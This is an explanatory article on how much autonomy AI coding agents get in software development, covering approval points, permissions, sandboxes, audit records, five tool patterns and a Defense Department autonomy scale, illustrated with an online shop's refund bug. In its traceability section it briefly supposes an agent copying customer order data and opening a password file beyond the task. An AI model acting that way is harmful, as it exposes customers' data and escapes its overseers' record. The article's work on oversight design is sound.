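# Human-in-the-loop and autonomous AI assistance in software development

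## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop?

In human-in-the-loop software development, an AI system writes or changes code and a person approves its steps along the way. In autonomous development, a person gives the AI system a task and sees the result when it has finished. Many arrangements fall between the two, with a person approving some steps, watching others and never seeing the rest. Approval takes time and attention, and it helps only if the person can tell a good step from a bad one. The main practical questions are which steps people can judge and what they need to judge them well.

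### One change, from request to release

All of these arrangements build on a routine that programmers established well before AI. Suppose an online shop mistakenly lets customers use the same discount code twice on one order. A staff member records this in the project's tracker, a shared list of things to fix or build. That entry is the request, which programmers usually call an issue or a ticket.

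A developer picks it up. The shop's code lives in a repository, a collection of files and the history of every change saved to them. She starts a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the shared version, finds the file that calculates prices, and edits four lines so that the program refuses a code already on the order. Her tools can show her the diff, which shows the lines she removed and added but not the thousands she left unchanged. When she is satisfied, she makes a commit, which saves the change to the history with her name, the time and a short message.

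Her change is not yet in the shared version of the code. To add it, she opens a pull request, a proposal that other people can read and comment on. In code review, a colleague reads the diff and might ask what happens if a customer removes the discount code and enters it again. Meanwhile, a server runs the automated tests, small programs that each try the software on a known case and check the result. For example, a 100-dollar order with a 10% discount code must cost 90 dollars, however many times the customer enters the code. Once the colleague has approved the change and the tests have passed, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared version. Finally, the team releases the new version by putting it on the machines that customers use, which developers call production.

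People made every decision in this chain, from what to ask for to when customers would get it, but much of their work went unrecorded. For example, nobody wrote down the dozen files the developer opened while looking for the fault, or the perhaps thirty commands they ran (typed instructions to the computer, such as to run a test or copy a file). This was usually acceptable because the team could still ask the developer.

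### From a language model to a coding agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, including code, to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes by predicting a short piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Its output is always text, whether that text is an explanation or working software. On its own, it cannot open a file in the shop's repository or find out whether the tests pass.

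Ordinary software around the model turns it into a coding agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, define coding agents as AI tools that use large language models and "can call external tools to carry out software development tasks". The surrounding software gives the model the task and a list of tools for searching the repository, reading and editing files, and running commands. The model then produces text, in an agreed format, that names a tool and what to use it on. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the model's input, and the model makes its next request. This repeats until the task is done or a limit is reached. To fix the discount fault, an agent might search for "discount", read the pricing file, change it, run the tests, get an error message, change the file again, rerun the tests and open a pull request.

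Permissions are rules that determine whether each of these requests goes through immediately, waits for a person's approval, or is refused by the surrounding software. A team might let its agent read and edit anything in the repository, require approval for any command that reaches the internet, and block access to the customer database. *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, a US Department of Defense (DoD) guide for military software teams, also recommends time limits, memory limits and restrictions on which tools an agent can use.

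### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of request, result and next request. A person is in the loop when the cycle stops at each step for their approval. A person is on the loop when the cycle runs without stopping, while they watch and can intervene. A person out of the loop sees only the results. Researchers have also defined finer scales of autonomy.

A developer working on the shop's code is in the loop when she reads and approves each action before the agent takes it, such as running the tests or making an edit. She is on the loop when she watches the agent work without approving each step, and stops it if it starts doing something she didn't ask for, such as rewriting the checkout page. She is out of the loop when she goes to lunch while the agent works and comes back to a pull request.

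These labels fit single decisions better than they fit people or products. The same developer may approve each command, watch the edits without approving them, and never learn which files the agent read. The developer who went to lunch is back in the loop once the pull request is waiting for her, provided that changes reach the shared version only when a person merges them. So the claim that a tool keeps a human in the loop means little unless we know which decision that human makes. Wu and colleagues distinguish two decisions that are easily confused: code review, which checks the changed code, and action approval, which allows or refuses a single action the agent requests. A colleague who reviews the whole diff will not learn from it about an earlier command that changed no code.

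A person on the loop, watching the AI work, can stop an action only if they notice it in time, and a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it. Requiring approval beforehand can prevent such a step, but the work must pause for each approval.

DoD's guide covers tools that offer suggestions, analysis or assistance but leave decision-making authority with people, and it describes this as the current state of most generative AI in software development. That description is now dated, as are the guide's examples, which include Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA 2, both from 2023. Agents now write whole changes, but a person can still decide whether to merge them. Making that decision meaningful remains hard. The guide quotes Ge Wang, a Stanford professor, who regards the human in the loop as a design problem of how to "incorporate useful, meaningful human interaction into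 the system". On that view, the design needs more than an approval button.

Whether a person is in the loop is a separate question from whether the work is synchronous or asynchronous. In synchronous work the developer is present while the agent runs. In asynchronous work she is away or busy with something else, and checks afterwards. A developer can sit in front of a running agent without reading any of its steps, and an agent working overnight can stop to wait for approval. Because that wait halts the work until someone responds, it gives teams that want asynchronous work a reason to settle permissions in advance. They can let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the customer database or to production, and save human judgment for the pull request.

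### Traceability, auditability, authority and accountability

Four terms help to compare these arrangements. Traceability means that a piece of code can be linked to the request, decision and author behind it. Auditability means that someone who was not there can reconstruct and check what was done, who did it and with what permission. Decision authority is the power to make a decision, such as approving a plan, allowing a command, merging code or releasing it. Accountability is the duty to explain the outcome, fix any problems and bear the consequences.

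Suppose an agent made the discount fix, and the developer committed it under her own name with the number of the original request in the message. Traceability is good, because a year later a colleague can go from any of the four changed lines to the commit, and from the commit to the original complaint. But while looking for the fault, the agent also copied a table of customers' orders into a temporary file and opened a settings file that contained a password. Neither step altered the code, so neither appears in the diff or the commit. If those orders later leak, an investigator will have a named author but no record of the commands, which makes auditability poor. Wu and colleagues make the general point that a command can delete data, and a file read can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the resulting code.

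The person with authority over an action can be different from the person accountable for it. In the same story, the developer had authority over the copying command, if the agent stopped to ask her, and her colleague had authority over the merge. The head of engineering, who saw neither, may have to explain the leak to the customers.

An investigator can't reliably reconstruct what an agent did by giving it the same task again. As DoD points out, the same prompt (the text that someone gives a model) may produce different results at different times or with different models, and a model can change in an unannounced update. A team therefore has to record whatever it will want to know later while the work is going on. DoD recommends logging prompts, model outputs and agent actions, together with the model version. In its example of two teams that adopt a code-generating tool, the team with no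 plan for records ends up with no trace of what the tool produced, while the other can trace generated code to a particular prompt and model version. The second team has solved most of the traceability problem, but for an audit it would also need a record of the agent's actions.

### From code completion to agents in the background

For most programmers, AI help began with code completion, in which the developer types the start of a line and the tool offers the rest. GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in 2022, made this familiar. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year, and developers began pasting code into a chat window and asking about it. Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments*, reviewed 89 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that completion and chat were the two dominant forms of AI help inside code editors. About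 53% of the studies dealt with Copilot. With either form, a person is in the loop almost automatically, since the code doesn't change until they accept a suggestion or paste in an answer. Agents that edit files and run commands themselves came next, followed by agents that work in the background on a remote server while the developer does something else. Use of AI tools of any kind rose from 44% of developers in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a review of the annual surveys run by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers.

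Estimates of how many developers now use agents vary. The highest comes from JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily, counting agents both on the developer's own machine and in the cloud. Stack Overflow's figures are lower. Wu and colleagues cite its surveys as showing that the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use rose from 14% to 37% over the same period.

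Some of the gap arises because Stack Overflow ran its survey earlier, in April, and included students, academic researchers and senior executives, while JetBrains counted only people in coding and closely related jobs. Neither company is neutral. JetBrains sells coding agents, though it reweights its sample to correct for people who already know its products. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers who mostly hear of the survey through the company's own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also reworded its main AI question in 2026, from use in the "development process" to use in one's "role at work", so it is risky to add that year to the 2023 to 2025 series. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but the direction is clear, and even the lower figure is a majority.

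Developers who use an agent every week may still write much of their code themselves. JetBrains also asked developers how they had produced the previous month's code. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports average answers of about 47% written fully by agents, 38% by the developer with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. (These add up to more than 100% because people chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only around 22% of developers left more than four fifths of their code to agents. These figures are developers' own estimates, which may be off, and they don't show who checked the code.

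Developers also use AI less for the riskier stages of software development. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% to find and fix faults, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair systems in production. Their trust is also conditional. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the largest group, 48% of the roughly 14,300 people who answered the question, said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Just under 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions.

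## How do the five ways of working with an AI on code differ?

How easily a developer can verify AI output depends partly on how she accesses the model, because this affects what project information the model has, what she can see, and whether anything has changed before she reviews it. DoD's guide sorts AI coding tools into five patterns, which correspond to standalone chat, editor plug-ins, AI-first workspaces, API integrations and agentic platforms.

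One small bug can illustrate all five ways. Suppose the online shop refunds the wrong tax. A customer bought a jacket for $100 when the sales tax was 8%, so he paid $108. The tax later rose to 9%. When he returns the jacket, the shop refunds him $109 because its code uses today's tax rate instead of the rate he paid.

The fix involves three files. The refund file contains the faulty calculation. The email file, which generates the message telling the customer how much to expect, repeats the faulty lookup. The order file defines what the shop stores about each sale, including the original tax rate, under the name `rate_charged`. To fix the bug completely, a developer has to read the order file and change the other two. A developer who knows only about the refund file will correct the payment but leave the email wrong, and a search for "refund" misses the email file because it uses the words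 "money back" throughout.

### Standalone chat

The developer opens Claude or ChatGPT in a browser, describes the complaint and pastes in the refund function (a function is a named piece of code that does one job). The model receives only her messages and that function. This is enough for it to point out the lookup of today's rate and write a corrected version. But unless she also pastes in the order file, the model doesn't have the shop's name for the stored rate. It may use the wrong name, such as `tax_rate`, and the new code will then fail the first time it runs.

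She copies the answer into the refund file, runs the tests and pastes any error message back into the chat herself. Some chat services can run code. Claude, for example, has a code-execution feature, which users must switch on before they can upload Excel spreadsheets, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*. But running a snippet there is different from running the shop's own tests with its settings and test data.

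Pasting gets tedious when a task involves more than a file or two, so chat services also accept uploads. Anthropic allows up to 20 files per chat. Users can also store reference files in a project to keep them available across conversations. A project can hold any number of files, but their total content must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Another shortcut is a link to GitHub, a website where many teams keep their repositories. In Claude, the user browses the repository and selects files and folders to add to the conversation. The link brings in the names and contents of files on one branch, but not the commit history or pull requests. If the programmer who wrote the faulty lookup explained it in a commit message, the model won't have that explanation. When files in a Claude project come from GitHub, the user also has to press a sync button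 to fetch later changes, so the model may be working from last week's refund code.

These links let the model read more, but not change anything. According to OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's GitHub app can search and analyse a repository but cannot push code to it. For that, OpenAI directs users to Codex, its coding agent.

When the developer copies code by hand, she handles every line that enters the project, though she can paste 200 lines without reading them. The bigger weakness is that the model sees only what she sends. She chose the refund file because she thought the fault was there, so the model cannot find the second fault, which is in an email file she didn't send.

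### Editor plug-in

With a plug-in, the developer gets suggestions without asking for them. She opens the refund file in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, deletes the faulty line and starts typing a new one. When she pauses, GitHub Copilot shows a possible continuation in dimmed text at her cursor. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, she can accept it with Tab, dismiss it with Escape, or accept only the next word or line. Copilot can also predict where her next edit should go. If she gives the refund function a new input, Copilot may suggest the matching change further down, where the file uses that function.

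The plug-in writes the prompt for her. It collects the code before and after the cursor, the file's name and type, information about other open tabs, and the project's structure and file paths, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*. Because developers usually type in the middle of a file, Copilot uses a technique called fill-in-the-middle, which gives the model the text on both sides of the cursor. If the line below the cursor multiplies the price by `rate`, that is strong evidence that the missing line has to define `rate`.

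The model receives only a small part of the project in detail, so its suggestions depend on which files are open. Copilot is more likely to suggest `rate_charged` if the order file is open in another tab. With the email file open, it may suggest the faulty lookup again, because suggestions can repeat mistakes in the surrounding code, as Microsoft warns. GitHub's *Application card* for the feature says that inline suggestions are based on the code the developer is writing, and so may miss larger design problems. The shop's code has such a problem, because it calculates the same tax in two places.

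Inline suggestions run no commands, and GitHub describes them as following human-in-the-loop principles because the user has to accept each one. But that decision can take well under a second, and programmers accept a suggestion with the same key they press all day to indent code. When GitHub tests a new model on some of its users, it measures, among other things, how often they accept suggestions. Acceptance rates indicate whether people found the suggestions useful at the time, but not whether the refunds are now correct.

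The developer can also say what she wants in a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores when it runs the program. If she types "use the tax rate stored on the order", Copilot drafts code to match. If she leaves the comment in place, it becomes a small record of her request, which an accepted suggestion alone does not provide.

### AI-first workspace

In an AI-first workspace, the developer describes the result and an agent does the searching and typing. Cursor is a prominent example. SpaceX renamed it Grok Build at the end of November 2026 but kept the agent harness that had made it popular (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Much of its documentation still uses the old name.

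A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and workflow. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the organisation's own arrangements. A harness in this sense determines what information the model gets, which actions it may take, how the team checks the results and where a person must decide.

To fix the refunds, the developer might type: "Refunds use today's tax rate instead of the rate on the order. Fix this and add a test." The agent first searches the project, using an index that Cursor keeps so that the agent can find code by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for code that calculates refund tax can therefore find the email file, even though that file uses the words "money back". The agent then opens the order file, finds `rate_charged`, and edits the refund and email files. It writes a test in which the tax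 was 8% at the time of sale and is 9% today, runs the tests, gets an error, corrects its code and runs them again. According to Cursor, the agent can take any number of steps during a task. It can also open a browser and take screenshots to check how a page looks.

The agent edits the project's files directly. The developer then reviews the changes in a diff and rejects any she doesn't want, as Cursor's *Agent mode* explains. An inline suggestion, by contrast, stays out of the file until she accepts it. This difference may not matter much for edits, because the code is still on her own machine and she can restore the old version. But commands can have effects she can't undo. If one of the shop's tests sends real emails, for example, rejecting the edits won't unsend them. Whether the agent has to ask before it runs a command depends on the permission settings.

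Cursor takes a snapshot of the files, called a checkpoint, before the agent makes significant changes, so that the developer can easily undo them. It stores checkpoints on the developer's machine, separately from the permanent history that Git keeps, so colleagues who download the repository don't get them. Cursor recommends using checkpoints only to undo the agent's work.

The agent can also ask the developer a question and continue reading files, making edits or running commands until she answers. For example, it might ask whether the new rule should also cover tax on delivery charges, and have changed the delivery code by the time she replies. This is a weaker form of control than action approval because the agent can act before she answers.

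Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* why an editor built around AI can do more than a plug-in. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) A plug-in has to work within its host editor's limits, and may have no access to some information about the running program, to the editor's internal signals or to a detailed history of the user's actions. An AI-first workspace connects the model to the core of the editor, which gives it more of this information and context from the whole project. The host's maker chooses these limits, though, and Microsoft has since built agents into VS Code itself.

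### Rule files

A language model has no information from earlier conversations unless the software around it supplies that information again. A developer who explained the shop's tax policy on Monday would have to repeat it on Tuesday. Rule files solve this by holding standing instructions, which the workspace adds to the start of the model's input. The shop could add a file that reads, "Any calculation about a past order must use the rates stored with that order."

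Cursor's *Rules* describes several ways to apply such a file. It can be included in every conversation, or only when the agent is working with certain files, such as those in the payments folder. It can also be included when the agent judges it relevant from a short description, or when the developer mentions it by name. Project rules are stored in the repository, so the whole team shares them and can see who changed them. Users can add their own preferences, and a team's administrators can set rules for everyone on the team. If rules conflict, team rules take precedence over project rules, and project rules over personal ones.

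Teams can also put plain instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, and Cursor reads CLAUDE.md files the same way. This makes it easier for people on one project to use different tools. But Cursor's rules don't affect its autocomplete. The tax rule would guide the agent, but a developer typing in the same window could still accept an autocomplete suggestion that breaks it.

Administrators can also "enforce" a rule, which means team members can't switch it off. The model may still not follow it, because a rule is only text added to the model's input. Cursor advises that such guidance "should not be your only security control".

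To study how developers use rule files, Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects and surveyed 99 developers. The developers rated rules about architecture (how the parts of a system fit together) as highly important, but the files consisted mainly of lower-level instructions about workflow and formatting. About 78% of the developers said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a new prohibition and leaving the existing rules alone. In the projects' histories, however, the most common reasons for a change were to add new context (29%) or to enrich what was there (26%).

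The researchers then examined 160 rule changes to see whether the projects' code and other files complied with the rules. Average compliance rose from 49% before the change to 72% afterwards. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the model reading the new rule, because a developer who has just written down a tax policy may also apply it to the code herself.

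Cai and colleagues review earlier results, which are mixed. One group found that instruction files can reduce the time an agent takes and the amount of text it processes. Another group found that automatically generated files did not consistently help agents complete tasks, and that files written by people helped only marginally. Another researcher found that models followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. The shop should probably write the tax rule anyway, since it takes only one sentence. It should also keep the automated test, because the test's result doesn't depend on the length of the conversation.

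### API integration

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. In an API integration, the team writes a script that sends text to a model and uses the reply. The script can run without anyone at a keyboard.

For the refund fault, the script might run whenever someone labels an issue as a bug. It would start from a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps to fill: "Here is a customer complaint: [complaint]. Here are the files that mention refunds: [files]. Find the likely cause and propose the smallest correction." The script fills the gaps, sends the prompt to the model and posts the answer as a comment on the issue for the developer to read later. The model changes no files and runs no commands. A more complex script could put the proposed change on a branch, run the tests and open a pull request. The team chooses how much the script does when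 writing it, and that choice applies to every later bug report.

The team also decides in advance what the model reads. The script above selects files that contain the word "refund", so it always leaves out the email file. DoD suggests adding a component that retrieves relevant internal material, such as design documents and past requests, and sends it with the prompt. This approach, known as retrieval-augmented generation, could supply the missing file if its search is good enough to connect "money back" with refunds.

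A team can manage templates like code. DoD recommends keeping them under version control, reviewing changes to them and testing what they produce. If the script's suggestions get worse, the team can check whether someone reworded the template shortly before. In a chat window, each developer words the request anew, so the team has no shared version to compare.

The team may also be able to pin the model, that is, use one specific version until the team chooses to change it. DoD advises freezing the version that a production system uses and trying any newer one in staging, a test copy of the system, before switching. That way, an unannounced update can't change how the refund script behaves. How firmly a team can pin a model depends on who hosts it. DoD rates reproducibility as high for models that a team runs itself, limited for those in controlled government clouds, and "none" for public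 services, where the vendor decides when to update. Even a pinned model's answers can vary.

A script's access can be narrow. In an example from an unofficial guide by konfuzian, Claude reviews each pull request when someone opens, updates or reopens it. The settings let the script read the repository and write to the pull request, but not change the code. If the developer fixed the refund file by hand and missed the email file, such a reviewer might notice the omission, but it could only leave a comment.

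An API call can also start an agent, so a script that calls an API can be a way to use an agentic platform. GitHub's *Features* describes how a team's own application can run Copilot's agent on the team's machines or on computers that GitHub hosts.

### Agentic platform

On GitHub, the developer can open the complaint in the project's tracker and assign it to Copilot, as she would to a colleague. She can also mention Copilot in a comment on an existing pull request, or send it a task from a workplace tool such as Slack. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* also describes how a team can have it start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as someone opening an issue. A customer-service employee could then start the agent by reporting the wrong refund, without any developer knowing.

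The agent works on a temporary machine in the cloud. According to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, it analyses the task and the repository, changes as many files as it needs to, and runs the tests and other automated checks. It saves the result on a branch, writes the commit messages and opens a pull request. The developer can then ask for improvements or approve and merge the change. GitHub's *About agent management* adds that she can also move the session to her own machine and continue there. She can read the GitHub session logs during or after the work, but the agent doesn't wait for her to do so.

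This separation limits the damage that a bad command can do. If the agent deletes a folder, it deletes only a copy on a temporary machine. By default, GitHub's agent can read only the repository it is working on, and it cannot change any other. It works on one branch at a time, opens one pull request for each task and stops after 59 minutes. These limits can also prevent useful work. If the shop kept its email code in a separate repository, the agent could not fix both halves of the fault in one run.

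The separation also has gaps. Administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, but the cloud agent doesn't apply those exclusions and can still see and edit the files. Teams can also connect the agent to outside tools and data, which makes it more useful but less isolated.

Because nobody is watching the agent work, the written request has to state the developer's intent more fully. In a workspace, she might see the agent open the wrong file and redirect it within a minute, but here she might not find out for most of an hour. If the issue said only "tax on refunds doesn't match", the agent could reasonably decide that the 109-dollar refund was right and the original receipt was wrong, and return a pull request that passed its tests but did the opposite of what the shop needed. One remedy is to ask for research and a plan first. Developers who start the task on GitHub's website can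 do this and revise the code before anyone opens a pull request, but tasks that arrive through Slack and similar tools go straight to a pull request.

Although the developer is further from the work, an agentic platform may leave a better record than a developer working with AI in an editor. GitHub says decisions from an editor session are "lost to time unless committed", whereas the cloud agent's work appears in commits and logs. GitHub has an interest in promoting its newer product, but it also sells the editor assistant, and the comparison is plausible. The cloud agent has to work through a system that keeps records, while a developer can accept twenty inline suggestions and commit only the final code.

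### Two ways to sort the tools

DoD's five patterns are based mainly on where the AI sits in relation to the developer's other tools. The guide gives examples of each, with benefits and challenges:

| Pattern | DoD's examples | Benefits | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chat | ChatGPT, Claude | Easy to access; quick for prototypes and learning | No integration with the organisation's workflows; no traceability or auditability; encourages use outside official channels |
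| Editor plug-in | GitHub Copilot, Continue.Dev | Speeds up basic code; familiar to developers | No architectural context; little control over prompts and their versions; prompts are hard to share between teams |
| AI-first workspace | Windsurf, OpenHands | Hides complexity; combines agents and tools | Redefines team roles; decisions are harder to trace; makes compliance and security checks more difficult |
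| API integration | OpenAI's API, Amazon's Bedrock, internally hosted models | High control; supports monitoring and prompt templates | Prompts need governance; the team must connect the model to its pipeline securely |
| Agentic platform | AutoGPT, DevAgent prototypes | Takes on complex tasks; can cover several stages, such as testing and release | Turns the developer into an "AI supervisor"; risk of unexpected behaviour; needs new ways to judge how far to trust it |

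A shorter reference sheet, DoD's *Human-Machine Interaction Patterns (HMT)*, uses the same five patterns. Neither version includes measurements, so the entries are best read as an experienced organisation's judgment of what to watch for. Some entries are also out of date, since chat services can now read repositories, and rule files let a team share and version many of the instructions that once stayed on each developer's machine. The complaint about traceability in standalone chat is still valid, because code pasted from a chat looks the same as code that someone typed. DoD could now add record-keeping to the benefits of agentic platforms, at least for a service like GitHub's.

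In *How Developers Interact with AI*, Treude and Gerosa (2025) propose eleven types of interaction between developers and AI, and describe the trigger, the AI's response, the developer's response and the output for each. In three types, the AI reacts without a request to what the developer is typing, to cues in the project or to the type of file she has open. In six others, she asks for help through a chat message, a typed command, highlighted code, a button, a comment or a keyboard shortcut. The last two begin with an event in the team's workflow, such as a new pull request, or with a call from another program.

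The two schemes divide work on the refund fault differently. If the developer uses a plug-in, she might pause while typing, write a comment, or highlight the faulty function and ask for a correction. Treude and Gerosa would count these as three types of interaction, while DoD has one pattern for all of them. If she asks the same question in ChatGPT and then in a chat panel inside her editor, Treude and Gerosa would count one type, called conversational assistance. DoD would separate the two, which is more useful for checking the answer because the editor can supply the order file, while in the browser she has to provide it herself. Treude and Gerosa's scheme better shows how deliberately she asked for help, since a suggestion that appears while she is typing interrupts her, whereas an answer to a question arrives when she is ready to think about it.

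Treude and Gerosa's categories fit agents less well. In all eleven types, the AI produces something and the developer then reviews, adapts or dismisses it. No type describes an agent that edits files and runs commands for half an hour before anyone sees the result, or a developer who approves those commands one by one. Some types are also hard to tell apart. The examples for workflow events and for calls from other programs both involve a tool that checks a pull request. Treude and Gerosa leave it to later studies to test the categories against how developers work.

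### One editor, several ways of working

Both schemes become harder to apply when one product supports several ways of working. VS Code began as an ordinary editor that could host an AI plug-in. Today, according to Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code*, it offers inline suggestions as the developer types, an agent in a panel beside the code, and a separate window for managing agents across several projects. Users can also schedule saved prompts. A cloud version, still in preview, can respond to events while the user's computer is off.

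Within that one editor, the developer chooses the model, the harness and the place where the agent works. Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness* lists harnesses from GitHub Copilot, Anthropic and OpenAI, and explains that picking a Claude model inside Copilot's harness does not switch to Anthropic's harness. According to Microsoft's *Agent sessions and where agents run*, an agent can run inside the editor, in a background program or on GitHub's servers. Closing the editor window stops an agent in the older "Local" harness, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, but an agent in the Copilot harness can keep working. Closing the editor may therefore not stop a refund fix that is going wrong.

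A local agent edits files on the developer's own machine but may still send its model requests, including parts of the shop's code, to a company's servers. Giving the agent a separate copy of the code doesn't always isolate it either. VS Code can have an agent work in a Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository, so that its edits don't collide with the developer's. Microsoft warns that this isn't a security boundary. A command the agent runs in the worktree may still reach other files on the developer's machine, which a command on GitHub's temporary machine could not do.

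A developer can also switch between these ways of working partway through a task. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a way to hand a task from the chat panel in VS Code to its cloud agent. Copilot typically does some research in the editor, asks the developer to confirm, then opens a draft pull request and continues in the background. The refund fix might start with an inline suggestion in the refund file. When the developer notices that the email is also wrong, she asks the agent in her editor to look for other cases, then hands the rest to the cloud agent. She has used three of the five ways of working without leaving her editor. The pull request will show what changed, but the reason for including the email file may be recorded only in a chat on her laptop.

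AI-first workspaces are moving in the same direction. A developer can give Cursor's agent a long-term goal to pursue until it is complete, or have a coordinating agent plan a large piece of work and divide it among other agents. Smith (2026) describes agents running in parallel in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, and sees verification becoming the biggest bottleneck. A person can hardly follow the edits of ten agents as they happen, so the workspace starts to resemble an agentic platform, though with a nicer interface.

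Mandl and Mandl avoid some of these difficulties by classifying organisations instead of tools. Their three stages are AI-assisted development, in which individuals use AI for separate tasks; AI-integrated development, in which AI is part of the team's shared workflow; and AI-driven development, in which agents do substantial work under defined controls. Two companies that use the same editor can be at different stages. They illustrate the framework with one mid-sized software company, a case they describe as exploratory. The case shows that the stages are plausible, but not that companies generally pass through them.

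A team deciding where people should check the work will therefore learn more from asking what starts the AI, who applies its changes and what remains afterwards than from the product's name. The answers below describe the usual form of each way of working, but a team can change many of them through its settings.

| Way of working | What starts it | Who or what applies changes | Default record |
|---|---|---|---|
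| Standalone chat | The developer sends a message | The developer, by copying and pasting | A conversation in the chat account, with no link to the repository |
| Editor plug-in (inline suggestions) | The developer types or pauses | The plug-in, after the developer accepts | The accepted code, once someone commits it |
| AI-first workspace | The developer describes a task | The agent, directly in the project's files; the developer reviews the edits afterwards | A conversation and local checkpoints, plus any commits |
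| API integration | An event, a schedule or another program | The team's script, or a person who reads its output | Whatever the team programmed the script to save |
| Agentic platform | An assigned task, a comment, a schedule or an event | The agent, on a separate branch; a person usually decides whether to merge | Commits, a pull request and a session log |

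## Who decides what at each level of autonomy?

Taking a software change from request to release involves at least six decisions: what to build, which plan to follow, which actions to take, which code to accept, when to merge it and when to release it. When the online shop's developer fixed the discount fault by hand, people made all six. An AI system can take over some of them, and the five ways of working differ in which ones it makes by default.

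| Way of working | What to build | Which plan | Which actions | Which code to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chat | The developer | The developer, often on the model's advice | The developer, who runs everything herself | The developer, by pasting it |
| Editor plug-in (inline suggestions) | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, one suggestion at a time |
| AI-first workspace | The developer | The agent, unless she asks to see a plan first | The agent, within its permission settings | The agent at first; the developer can reject edits afterwards |
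| API integration | The script's author, for a whole class of tasks | Mostly the script's author | The script's author, in advance | The script, or whoever reads its output |
| Agentic platform | Whoever assigns the task, or an event | The agent, unless someone asks to see a plan first | The agent, within limits that the team or vendor sets in advance | The agent on its own branch; a reviewer at the pull request |

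At all five levels, people normally decide on both merging and releasing code. On some teams the two are a single decision, because a server automatically releases every merged change to customers.

Someone who has no part in a task can decide which actions an agent may take. According to the consultancy VirtusLab, since September 2026 GitHub has let company administrators choose which commands, file operations and internet domains Copilot's agents may use, and developers can't override those choices.

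Software can even decide whether to accept code. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* holds people accountable for every decision that requires judgment. But in the process outlined on Anthropic's training site, agents review the code in layers and people review only regulated and critical work, so someone still has to decide what counts as critical.

### The Defense Department's scale from 0 to 5

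DoD's list of five patterns doesn't settle how much an agent may do within each one. A companion guide, Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, does so with a six-level scale. (Code.mil is the department's website for software guidance.)

| Level | What the AI may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Suggest | Give advice, without editing files or running commands | Reads the advice and decides independently |
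| 1: Draft artifacts | Draft text, plans, checklists or pieces of code | Reviews the draft and makes the changes by hand |
| 2: Propose changes | Produce a diff and a test plan | Reviews both, then applies or rejects the change |
| 3: Bounded execution | Run commands in a confined environment, such as a sandbox, with limits and rollback conditions agreed beforehand | Monitors the work, reviews the results and can undo them |
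| 4: Create pull request | Open a pull request with supporting evidence, but not merge it | Reviews the pull request and decides whether to merge |
| 5: Autonomous merge or deploy | Merge and release without approval | Monitors the system and handles exceptions |

A level applies to one task, not to a team or a tool. In a single session, a developer might use level 0 while restructuring sensitive code and level 2 for routine tests. Code.mil emphasizes that she should choose the level explicitly, because otherwise the tool's default settings determine it.

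The guide recommends level 1 or 2 for general use, and level 0 or 1 at first for teams that handle more sensitive data. It advises most organisations against level 5, which needs formal governance and executive permission. Higher stakes call for lower levels even when the AI doesn't change anything itself. For example, the guide puts searching for security flaws at level 1 or 2, because a person should check every finding before acting on it, but puts automated testing by an agent at level 3.

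Authority shifts unevenly along the scale. From level 0 to level 2, the AI does more of the writing, but the person keeps every decision. At level 3, the AI begins to choose actions. At level 4, it can propose a change to the team, and at level 5 it takes over both merging and release.

Code.mil places standalone chat at levels 0 to 1, editor plug-ins at 0 to 2, AI-first workspaces at 1 to 4, API integrations at 2 to 4 and agentic platforms at 3 to 5. These ranges are typical, and the shop's refund script is one exception. It was an API integration that only posted its analysis as a comment, which is level 0 or 1. An agent that edits files and runs commands on the developer's own machine doesn't fit any level exactly. It goes beyond level 2, where the developer applies the changes herself, but it lacks the confined environment that level 3 requires.

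### Why presence matters more than the interface

The range for AI-first workspaces is wide because work can be supervised or unsupervised in the same window. Code.mil argues that the oversight a task needs depends on whether a person is present while the AI works, regardless of the interface.

Suppose the developer asks an agent in her workspace to correct the refund email, and reads each step as it appears. She then starts a second agent on the delivery charges and leaves for a meeting. The interface is the same, but nobody is watching for mistakes. Code.mil therefore requires the safeguards of asynchronous work for the second task: a planned review point, approval criteria and an audit trail.

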